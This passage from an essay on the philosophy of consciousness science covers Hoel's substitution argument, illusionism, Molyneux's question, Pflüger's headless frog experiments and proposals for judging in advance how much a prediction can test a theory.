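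We can check a thermometer with another thermometer, but we have no second way to check for consciousness that everyone accepts. So the substitution still creates a problem, because we can't test what the theory implies about the copy, but it doesn't show that the implication is false. Hoel partly allows for this. He says that researchers should state the assumptions behind their inferences, and his example is a theory that implies a very simple system is more conscious than a human. This counts against the theory only if simple behaviour is evidence of little consciousness.

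The charge of triviality may hold for GNWT's claim about what consciousness is, but not for its predictions about the brain. Hoel quotes Dennett's view that global accessibility *is* consciousness rather than its cause, and argues that this would make GNWT unfalsifiable, since reports express the same accessible information. But GNWT's supporters also predicted when and where the brain would broadcast that information, and those predictions could be wrong. Cogitate, for example, did not find the second burst they predicted.

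Two verdicts about consciousness can differ even if both depend on behaviour. A theory could imply that only systems able to learn a new rule are conscious, while experimenters rely on what a system says about itself. Some systems might claim to be conscious but fail to learn. Hoel prefers theories based on continual learning, because a fixed copy can't keep matching a system that continues to change.

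Hoel applies his argument to large language models, whose connections stay fixed once they are in use. A table of outputs could in principle replace such a model, and Hoel argues that no testable, non-trivial theory could count the table as conscious. He infers that no such theory could count the model as conscious either, and concludes that it isn't. The last step assumes that the truth about consciousness is testable, which is the point in question. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask what follows if consciousness requires biology. They imagine a chip that replaces part of a patient's brain and processes information in the same way. If living tissue matters in itself, the patient may have lost some experience while still reporting it, and nobody could find out. If it matters because it can process information in ways that chips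 cannot, supporters of this view can name the relevant biological feature and predict that experience will disappear without it. Klatzmann and Doerig think there is little evidence for such a feature so far.

### Do philosophical questions always escape the data?

Some philosophers think it is normal for questions in their subject to be untestable. Sarıhan (2017), in *Philosophical Puzzles Evade Empirical Evidence*, argues that experiments can't settle philosophical questions about the mind because those questions are about concepts.

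One example is whether we see the world directly, as naive realists believe. Some scientists think hallucinations show that we are only ever aware of an image the brain constructs. Sarıhan replies that this depends on what "see" means. We can just as well say that a hallucinating person sees nothing and only seems to see. And if hallucinations could settle the question, people would have settled it long before neuroscience.

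Sarıhan makes a similar point about mind and brain. However closely researchers match mental states to brain states, brain scans would look the same whether the two are identical or merely occur together.

Both examples are convincing. The general claim is harder to assess, because Sarıhan says that any question data could settle is scientific, not philosophical, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. Sarıhan also accepts that some questions have moved from philosophy to science, including whether the eyes send out beams and how living things came to be so diverse. The ancient Greeks could not have used the claim to learn that experiments could answer the question about beams.

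Data can also bear on a philosophical question without settling it. Hume's followers could still defend their position after the experiments on collisions, but the results made it much less likely that people only infer a launch from the movements they see. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, denies that there is a sharp line between philosophy and science, and his view fits cases like this one better than a sharp line does.

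Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, makes the narrower claim that experiments rarely settle disputes about what consciousness is, as opposed to what it does. Yang's example is Cogitate, after which supporters of both GNWT and IIT claimed partial success. Those theories disagree about what consciousness does as well as what it is, which is why each could fail some of its tests. The imaginary dispute between feedback and function is only about what consciousness is, since the two sides agree about everything that feedback does in the brain.

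### Is there a fact about whether consciousness is an illusion?

Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish, say that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, although it seems to us that it does. Many other physicalists say that it exists and is a physical process in the brain. They add that we could not have worked this out just by thinking about our concept of experience, in the same way that nobody could have worked out that water is H<sub>2</sub>O by thinking about the word "water".

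Illusionists and a posteriori physicalists both believe that everything in the concrete world is physical. They disagree about whether being non-physical is part of what "conscious" means. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Christopher Devlin Brown and David Papineau argue that neither side is right, because the word's meaning leaves this open.

Brown and Papineau compare two episodes from the history of science. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. When scientists found no such fluid, they said caloric did not exist. People also once thought stars were fixed to spheres that turned around the earth. When astronomers found no spheres, they continued to believe that stars existed. Brown and Papineau think people could have made the opposite choice in either case, saying that caloric had turned out to be a kind of motion, or that the lights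 in the sky had turned out not to be stars.

When everyone thought that all stars were on a celestial sphere, nobody needed to decide whether being on one was part of the meaning of "star". Similarly, chemists today don't need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the meaning of "atom". People used to be confident that conscious states were not physical, so they never had to decide whether being non-physical was part of the meaning of "conscious".

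If Brown and Papineau are right, the dispute between illusionists and their opponents fails Chalmers's test for a substantive disagreement. Once both sides stop using the word "conscious", they can agree about what the brain does and what people say about their experiences, and they will give every experimental result the same probability. The theorists who disagree about feedback and function also give every result the same probability, but they still disagree about whether an unfolded network feels anything. Brown and Papineau think illusionists and their opponents have nothing left to disagree about.

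Brown and Papineau do not say that every question about consciousness is like this. We can ask, without using the word "conscious", whether someone who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room learns a new fact on first seeing red. But that question divides physicalists from dualists. Brown and Papineau also accept that people can have practical reasons to prefer one way of speaking. For example, if the people of Salem had stopped believing in magic, they would probably have stopped calling the accused women witches.

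Others think the meaning of "conscious" is less open. Some years earlier, Tartaglia had argued in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that our concepts of experience are "rich and theoretically committal". When he attends to how red a flower looks, he seems to find an inner display of colour unlike anything on the petals or in his brain. If the concept includes such a display, a physicalist should say that nothing fits the concept. Brown and Papineau answer a similar objection by noting that people also found it very natural to think of stars as fixed to spheres. This comparison is weaker if Tartaglia is right. People could point at a star whatever they believed about spheres, but if there is no inner display, it is less clear what we are pointing at when we attend to our experience.

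Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla*, defends illusionism even on "innocent" definitions of phenomenal consciousness. If that defence succeeds, illusionists don't need the demanding definition that Brown and Papineau attribute to them, and the dispute may have some substance after all.

Frankish treats illusionism as a research programme for explaining why consciousness seems to have properties that nothing physical could have. People may simply have a false belief, or the brain may have something like an inner sense that monitors the brain's activity and misrepresents it, much as our eyes can mislead us about a drawing. Experiments might well distinguish these two explanations. But physicalists who think consciousness is real also have to explain why it seems non-physical, and they could accept either one.

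## Can one tell in advance whether a distinction will make a difference?

Illusionists and their physicalist opponents can tell before any experiment that they would accept the same results. Most disputes are harder to judge in advance. Two old disputes looked testable to the people involved, but the experiments left the main question open.

### A newly sighted child and a cube

In 1688 William Molyneux wrote to John Locke about a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. He asked whether this person, if they gained sight, could tell which was which just by looking. Locke and Molyneux thought not, because people have to learn from experience how the things they feel will look. Leibniz thought the person could work it out by reasoning. Since the two sides gave opposite answers, it seemed that testing a suitable person would settle the question.

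Surgeons can give sight to children born with cataracts by replacing the clouded lenses. Where the operation is unavailable, some of these children grow up almost blind. A project in northern India offered them free surgery. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five of the patients, aged 8 to 17, as soon as their eye patches came off after two days of recovery.

In the test Morales and Firestone describe, each child examined a solid shape from a toy set and then had to pick out the same shape from a pair. The children were nearly always right when they either felt all the shapes or saw all of them. But when they felt the first shape under a table and then looked at the pair on the tabletop, they did no better than chance.

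Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. Yet some of the children did well at the same task only days later. They may have quickly learned how felt shapes look, as Locke would expect, or they may have been unable to see shapes properly at first.

The philosopher John Schwenkler argued that the children's sight may have been too blurred for them to make out the objects' three-dimensional shapes. They could still match one seen object to another, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* (2015) explains that, in his view, they may have done this using a simple feature such as the number of lines. In the same way, you can match two words in a script you can't read.

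Schwenkler suggested letting the children move around the objects, or using flat shapes. Kevin Connolly replied that newly sighted children may not be able to use the depth cues from moving around, and preferred flat shapes. The 2015 paper raises difficulties for flat shapes too, but does not treat them as insoluble.

Researchers could also test the children's sight more strictly each day, for example by checking whether a child recognises a seen object from a new angle, which is hard to do by counting lines. If children passed this test and still could not match felt shapes to seen ones, Locke's side would have much better evidence. If they began to pass both tests on the same day, Schwenkler's explanation would be more plausible.

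Experiments on animals can avoid the problem of poor sight. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) reports an experiment on chicks hatched in darkness, which does not harm their vision. The chicks could touch either smooth or bumpy objects for 24 hours before they saw light for the first time. Chicks that had touched smooth objects then approached a smooth-looking object more than chicks that had touched bumpy ones did.

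So some animals can connect touch and sight without having learned to, but Locke was talking about people. Smooth and bumpy may also be easier to tell apart than a cube and a sphere. And a chick walks and feeds itself soon after hatching, so it may need more innate abilities than a human baby.

Molyneux's question can also be read in more than one way. On the standard reading, which *Investigating what felt shapes look like* (2016) sets out, the question is whether vision and touch share a common spatial structure, and the newly sighted person is not allowed to reason their way to an answer. But Leibniz answered yes because he thought reasoning would be enough. If a newly sighted child identified a cube by counting its corners, that would support Leibniz without showing that cubes look the way they feel.

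Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on Nicholas Altieri's article *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with Altieri that a belief in innate ideas commits someone to answering yes to Molyneux's question only if they also assume that the senses share a code from birth or automatically translate into one. Someone who believes that the idea of a cube is innate could therefore accept Held's result and keep that belief.

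### The headless frog

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger set out to show that the spinal cord can be conscious without the brain. Many physiologists thought that a reflex, such as blinking, was a mechanical response in which the mind played no part. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, gives the procedure for Pflüger's best-known experiment:

1. Remove or destroy a frog's brain, leave its spinal cord intact, and hang the frog from a hook.
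2. Touch its thigh with paper dipped in acid, and note which foot it uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Wash the acid off and wait five minutes.
4. Cut off that foot and apply the acid again.

The frog usually wipes the acid away with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against something nearby, rather than just waving its stump. If finding a new way to reach the same goal is a sign of consciousness, a headless frog seems to be conscious.

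The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned such movements before its brain was removed. But frogs also coped with situations they had probably never met. When an experimenter held one of a frog's legs straight up and put acid on it, the frog raised its other leg into the same position to wipe the acid off.

Physiologists soon agreed about what frogs could do after losing each part of the brain. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres could still jump and swim when prompted, but it could no longer jump if it also lost the cerebellum. In 1871 William Rutherford reported that Pflüger's experiment worked even without the medulla, the lowest part of the brain.

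They still disagreed about what this meant. George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who supported Pflüger, said he could show you a headless animal doing whatever you chose as the sign of sensation and will. You would then have to accept that headless animals feel, or admit that you had no evidence that intact ones do.

In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled with its front legs and dragged the back ones. When he irritated the back, the back legs tried to crawl and the front ones lay still. He argued that if lying still showed that the back legs had lost their will, it showed the same of the front legs, which were still connected to the brain.

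T. H. Huxley answered in 1874 by denying that consciousness controls behaviour in any animal, including healthy people. He compared it to the steam whistle on a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. This view, now called epiphenomenalism, allowed Huxley to accept all the experiments and still deny that the frog's spinal cord was conscious.

Huxley based that denial on people with brain injuries, who lose consciousness although their spinal cords still work. He therefore thought a frog's cord was unlikely to be conscious either. Lewes could reply that the cord might have a separate consciousness that the brain cannot report. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute this, but dismissed it anyway. Cohen and Dennett's patient with the disconnected colour area raises the same difficulty.

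William James wrote in 1890 that such arguments "can eat each other up to all eternity". Klein argues that no experiment ever ended the dispute. Physiologists gradually sided with Huxley because research that treated behaviour as mechanical reflexes was so productive. In a 1911 textbook, Walter Cannon explained to students how to repeat Pflüger's experiment, then simply told them that purposive movements need not be intended.

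Klein concludes that the two sides had adopted different conventions for doing research, and that such conventions are neither true nor false. The history doesn't seem to support that strong a conclusion. The success of research on reflexes was a good reason to do more of it, but weak evidence about whether the spinal cord is conscious, because research that doesn't address consciousness can succeed either way. There may still be a fact about whether the frog's spinal cord is conscious, just as there are facts about dinosaurs that left no trace.

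### How central is a prediction?

Philosophers have recently proposed ways to judge a test before anyone runs it. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, builds on Imre Lakatos, who divided a scientific theory into a core and a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists usually respond to a failed prediction by changing those assumptions. Negro suggests that the more assumptions separate a prediction from the core, the less its result should matter. He compares this to closing stations in London, where closing Liverpool Street causes more trouble than closing Cockfosters, at the end of a line.

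For example, IIT's core claim is that consciousness is integrated information. To predict that the back of the brain is sufficient for conscious perception, the theory's supporters also need a particular mathematical definition of phi and facts about how neurons in different areas connect. If the prediction fails, they can revise the definition or their assumptions about the anatomy.

Negro also values bold predictions, which rival theories do not share. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, while the Newtonian figure was 0.87. Physicists could tell beforehand that a measurement near 1.75 would favour Einstein's theory, and in 1919 two expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61. But in consciousness research, several theories often share a prediction. Finding detailed visual content in the prefrontal cortex would have fit GNWT, but also some higher-order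 theories.

A third consideration is whether researchers built the theory to explain the result. Negro, borrowing an image from Robert Nozick, compares doing so to shooting an arrow at a blank wall and then painting a bullseye round it. The results of Sperling's letter experiment were among Victor Lamme's reasons for proposing recurrent processing theory, so they support it little, if at all. Nobody designed IIT to explain them, and Negro thinks they can count as a prediction of IIT even though they are decades older than the theory. This depends on reading the experiment as evidence of overflow, a reading that many people reject.

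In *Prediction maps as a gateway to better understand and test scientific theories*, Negro, Elbaz and colleagues (2026) turn the idea of a core and a periphery into a diagram. Each claim or prediction is a point, and an arrow leads from one point to another if the first supports the second. They score how central each prediction is using measures from network analysis such as PageRank, which gives a point a high score if many well-supported points lead to it.

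The two approaches seem to disagree about IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony between visual areas. Chis-Ciure points out that in 2024 Negro judged this prediction, like the others in the Cogitate experiment, "quite peripheral" because it relies on many assumptions about the brain. But on the 2026 map, this prediction has the highest PageRank of all IIT's neural predictions, at 0.049.

Both can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a theory's core supports three assumptions about the brain. Each of these supports a separate assumption about what electrodes will record, and those three together support prediction P. The core also directly supports another prediction, Q. P is three steps from the core and Q is only one, but with the usual settings PageRank gives P about five times Q's score, because so much of the theory leads to P.

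This example also suggests why a high score is not a sign of a decisive test. If P fails, the theory's supporters can blame any of six assumptions instead of the core, whereas if Q fails they can blame only the core. In real theories even Q would need some assumptions, but the number would still affect how easily supporters could defend the core.

Negro and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how someone draws the map, and that a map can leave out assumptions. The map also contains no probabilities, so it can show that a prediction depends on an assumption about electrodes, but not how likely that assumption is to be true. That likelihood affects how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in the theory.

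### What would a failure have counted against?

Chis-Ciure worries about a pattern he calls the one-way ratchet, in which a theory's supporters credit a successful prediction to the whole theory but blame a failed one on the measurements. His remedy, the Reach Principle, is that a success supports only what a failure would have counted against. For example, if a failed prediction would have led supporters to doubt only the electrodes, a successful one doesn't support their theory of consciousness.

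The principle has a basis in simple arithmetic. Suppose an experiment has three possible outcomes, and two views give them these probabilities:

| Outcome | First view | Rival view | Difference | Confidence in the first view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 17% |

Each view's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences between them must add up to zero. If the first view gives one outcome a higher probability than its rival does, it must give some other outcome a lower one. So anyone who would count outcome 1 in favour of the first view must count outcome 3 against it. If all the differences were zero, no result could favour either view.

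A test can sometimes lower confidence in a view much more than it can raise it, and one can calculate this in advance. Suppose the probability of success is 0.99 on one view and 0.9 on its rival. A success would raise an undecided person's confidence in the first view from 50% to only 52%, while a failure would lower it to 9%.

Chis-Ciure admits that the arithmetic applies only when both views give definite probabilities, which theories of consciousness rarely do. Without such probabilities, the Reach Principle is a rule about what people may claim in public. It lets a theory's supporters blame a failure mostly on an auxiliary assumption, which is often reasonable. But they may credit the theory's core with a success only if they said in advance which result would count against it, even slightly.

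To record this, Chis-Ciure has revised the Measure Centrality Index, which he and two colleagues proposed in 2024. The original index ranked measures by how much of a theory its supporters would have to change if a prediction about that measure failed, from nothing to the whole framework. The new version is a table that researchers fill in before the experiment. For each possible outcome, it lists what that outcome would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change.

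Nobody made such a table for Pflüger's frog, but the first part might have looked like this:

| Outcome | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The frog uses its other foot | The claim that a reflex always produces the same movement |
| The frog waves its stump | The claim that the spinal cord can find a new way to reach a goal |
| The frog does not move | Nothing, since the operation may have damaged the cord |

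Consciousness doesn't appear in the table. To add it, both sides would first have to agree that finding a new way to reach a goal is a sign of consciousness, and Huxley did not agree. The experiment was a good test of what the spinal cord can do, and Pflüger's success supported a claim about the cord's abilities.

A prediction map could not replace such a table. Chis-Ciure imagines two versions of a theory with the same claims, predictions and measures. Supporters of the first agree that a failure would count against their account of the brain, while supporters of the second will blame any failure on how they estimated the result. The two versions have identical maps and scores, but a success should count more in favour of the first.

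He also found gaps in the Cogitate documents that people could have noticed before the results came in. One part of the preregistration required synchrony for pictures of every duration, but the detailed analysis plan left out the shortest durations. The summary of the pass criteria did not limit the frequency of the rhythms, so nobody had settled whether synchrony at a lower frequency would count as a pass. IIT's supporters later said their prediction concerned fast gamma rhythms, and then suggested that it might be wrong about the frequency.

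If IIT's supporters now predict slower rhythms, they can test that. Under Chis-Ciure's rule, the old failure still counts as a failure, and earlier evidence supports only the parts of the theory that the revision has kept.

The rule still relies on judgement. People have to agree which parts of a theory are deeper than others, and a supporter could formally put the core at risk by naming an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. But other people can see this in the table, which they couldn't do if supporters decided what a result meant only after they knew it.

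### Opposed predictions and silence

Sometimes a theory makes no prediction about a measurement. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) examined what 12 accounts of consciousness imply about ten things researchers could measure. They separate measurements about which theories make opposed predictions from those about which most theories make no prediction, and argue that only the first kind can be used to decide between theories.

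Of the ten accounts that concern individual moments of consciousness, nine predict which activity in the cortex accompanies consciousness, though Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige had to infer three of these predictions. Only two accounts imply anything about how many possible actions are competing at the time. One is supramodular interaction theory, according to which consciousness lets separate brain systems interact when they would move the same muscles in different ways, as when you hold your breath and badly want to breathe.

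Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige say that GNWT makes no prediction about whether competition between actions affects what people consciously see, so an experiment showing that it does would not count against the theory. Such a result would not refute GNWT, but it could still favour a theory that predicts the effect. Suppose the effect has a probability of 0.9 under supramodular interaction theory, while someone who accepts GNWT has no idea whether it will occur and gives it 0.5. Finding the effect would then favour supramodular interaction theory by 1.8 to 1, and not finding it would favour GNWT by 5 to 1.

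The 0.5 comes from the supporter rather than from GNWT, which weakens this evidence. Another supporter might think the effect quite likely for reasons unrelated to GNWT and give it 0.9 too, in which case the result would favour neither theory. Asking supporters for a figure before the experiment would at least prevent them from choosing one to suit the result.

The clearest opposition Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige found concerns conflicts within the body that do not involve voluntary muscles. Supramodular interaction theory says these conflicts never need consciousness, while predictive-processing and higher-order theories seem to imply that consciousness can play a part. Nobody can test this properly yet, because there is no validated way to tell whether someone is conscious of a bodily state without asking them. The predictions that consciousness can play a part are also the two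 researchers' own interpretation, so they recommend asking the theories' supporters to confirm them first.

Apparent gaps also depend on what you choose to measure. Three of the ten measurements overlap with a theory that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige are developing, as they disclose. When they repeated the exercise with 12 dimensions devised by other researchers, every dimension was covered by at least one theory.

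### Which distinctions has the field earned?

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also propose a test for distinctions themselves. A distinction is justified if researchers can measure each side independently and have found cases where one varies without the other that survive attempts to explain them away. They think the distinctions between unconscious processing, conscious content and access pass this test. Among their examples is evidence that frontal activity varies with the act of reporting, not with what the person sees.

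They think the field has not justified a strict division between phenomenal and access consciousness, because no measurement could establish that experience occurs without access. They recommend measuring particular capacities separately, so that each claim has to be about something observable.

This is a reasonable way to decide which distinctions an experimenter can rely on today, but it doesn't help much in predicting which will become useful. When the Florentine experimenters melted paraffin and ice, they had not yet established the distinction between heat and temperature, and they needed it because their measurements conflicted. The claim that no measurement could establish a distinction is also much stronger than the claim that none has, and Ostwald was wrong when he made the stronger kind of claim about tautomers.

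Their example about frontal activity is less secure than their test requires, because researchers later recorded prefrontal neurons in monkeys that made no report. A distinction can therefore seem justified at first and later need defending again. Block's distinction led to useful experiments on late cues and confidence, even though they did not establish that we experience more than we can access.

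### Better theories or better measures?

In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) considers two ways these difficulties might disappear as the science improves, but doubts that either is sure to work.

Even if researchers tested theories against each other until one won, the winner might not settle every hard case, because many theories make no prediction about some of them. Information spreads widely through a garden snail's nervous system, for example, and GNWT doesn't determine whether that is enough for consciousness.

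The theories also describe different processes, such as broadcasting, self-monitoring and combining information, and brains do all of them. Research on each can therefore make progress without showing which one is responsible for experience. An experiment could decide between the theories only where they disagree about whether someone is conscious. In such cases people may reasonably rely on the theory they already accept, and so their views diverge further.

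The other way is to improve the measures gradually. People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that fluids expand as they get hotter to the touch, used this to build thermometers, and eventually trusted the thermometers over their own hands. Researchers could similarly start with cases where everyone agrees that a person is conscious of something, and find out which abilities accompany that consciousness. One such ability is quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If masking a stimulus removed the same group of abilities in fish as in people, that would be evidence that fish are conscious.

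McKilliam's worry is that there may be more than one group of abilities to find. He uses an analogy with Newton's method, which finds where a function *f* equals zero by improving a guess *x* again and again:

new *x* = *x* − *f*(*x*)/*f*′(*x*)

Here *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the function at *x*. The function *x*² − 4 equals zero at both 2 and −2. If you start with a guess of 1, the method gives 2.5, 2.05, and about 2.001. If you start with −1, it gives −2.5, −2.05, and about −2.001. Both calculations are correct, but they settle on different precise answers because they started from different guesses.

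In the study of consciousness, researchers who start by trusting what people say about their experience may settle on abilities related to broadcasting and self-monitoring, while those who start by trusting how well people perform when they have to guess may settle on abilities related to perception. Both groups could have reliable instruments that give conflicting results. McKilliam is nevertheless optimistic, and suspects that researchers agree more than they seem to about starting with people's own reports.

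It would also be a discovery if two reliable instruments disagreed. People who reached 2 and −2 could compare their work and learn that the function has two solutions. Likewise, if researchers found two stable groups of abilities, they would have a good reason to split the concept of consciousness, as investigators split "degree of heat". But they would not learn from this whether one of the groups, or both, comes with experience.

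### What could people have seen beforehand?

Pflüger could have foreseen the problem with his frog experiment in 1853. His conclusion depended on treating purposive behaviour as a sign of consciousness, and he could have asked his opponents beforehand whether they accepted that. But he had no way of knowing how much they would give up to avoid his conclusion. Huxley's claim that consciousness has no effect on anyone's behaviour came two decades later, partly in response to the experiments.

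With Molyneux's question, there had been a warning since 1728, when the surgeon William Cheselden reported that a boy whose cataracts he had removed could not at first tell things apart by shape. Held and colleagues did check whether the children could match objects by sight alone. Schwenkler pointed out only after they had published that children might pass this check without seeing shapes.

The IIT prediction falls between these cases. Anyone could have read the preregistration and asked which frequencies counted. They could also have predicted that few patients would have electrodes in the right places, because doctors place them for medical reasons. But researchers learned only from the data that the visual areas' separate responses to the picture explained most of the synchrony.

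People can usually check beforehand whether the two sides expect different results, and whether both accept the assumption linking those results to the distinction. They can also look for a separate test of that assumption. These checks take little effort, and if one fails, that is a good reason to redesign the experiment. It is a much weaker reason to abandon the distinction, since someone may later find a new method, as Knorr did by cooling ethyl acetoacetate.

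A good answer is not a guarantee either, because there may be explanations the researchers haven't thought of. The best protection is probably to ask an opponent to look for them. If a follower of Leibniz had seen Held's plan before the first operation, they would have had a strong motive to ask how a child might match two toys by sight without seeing the shape of either.
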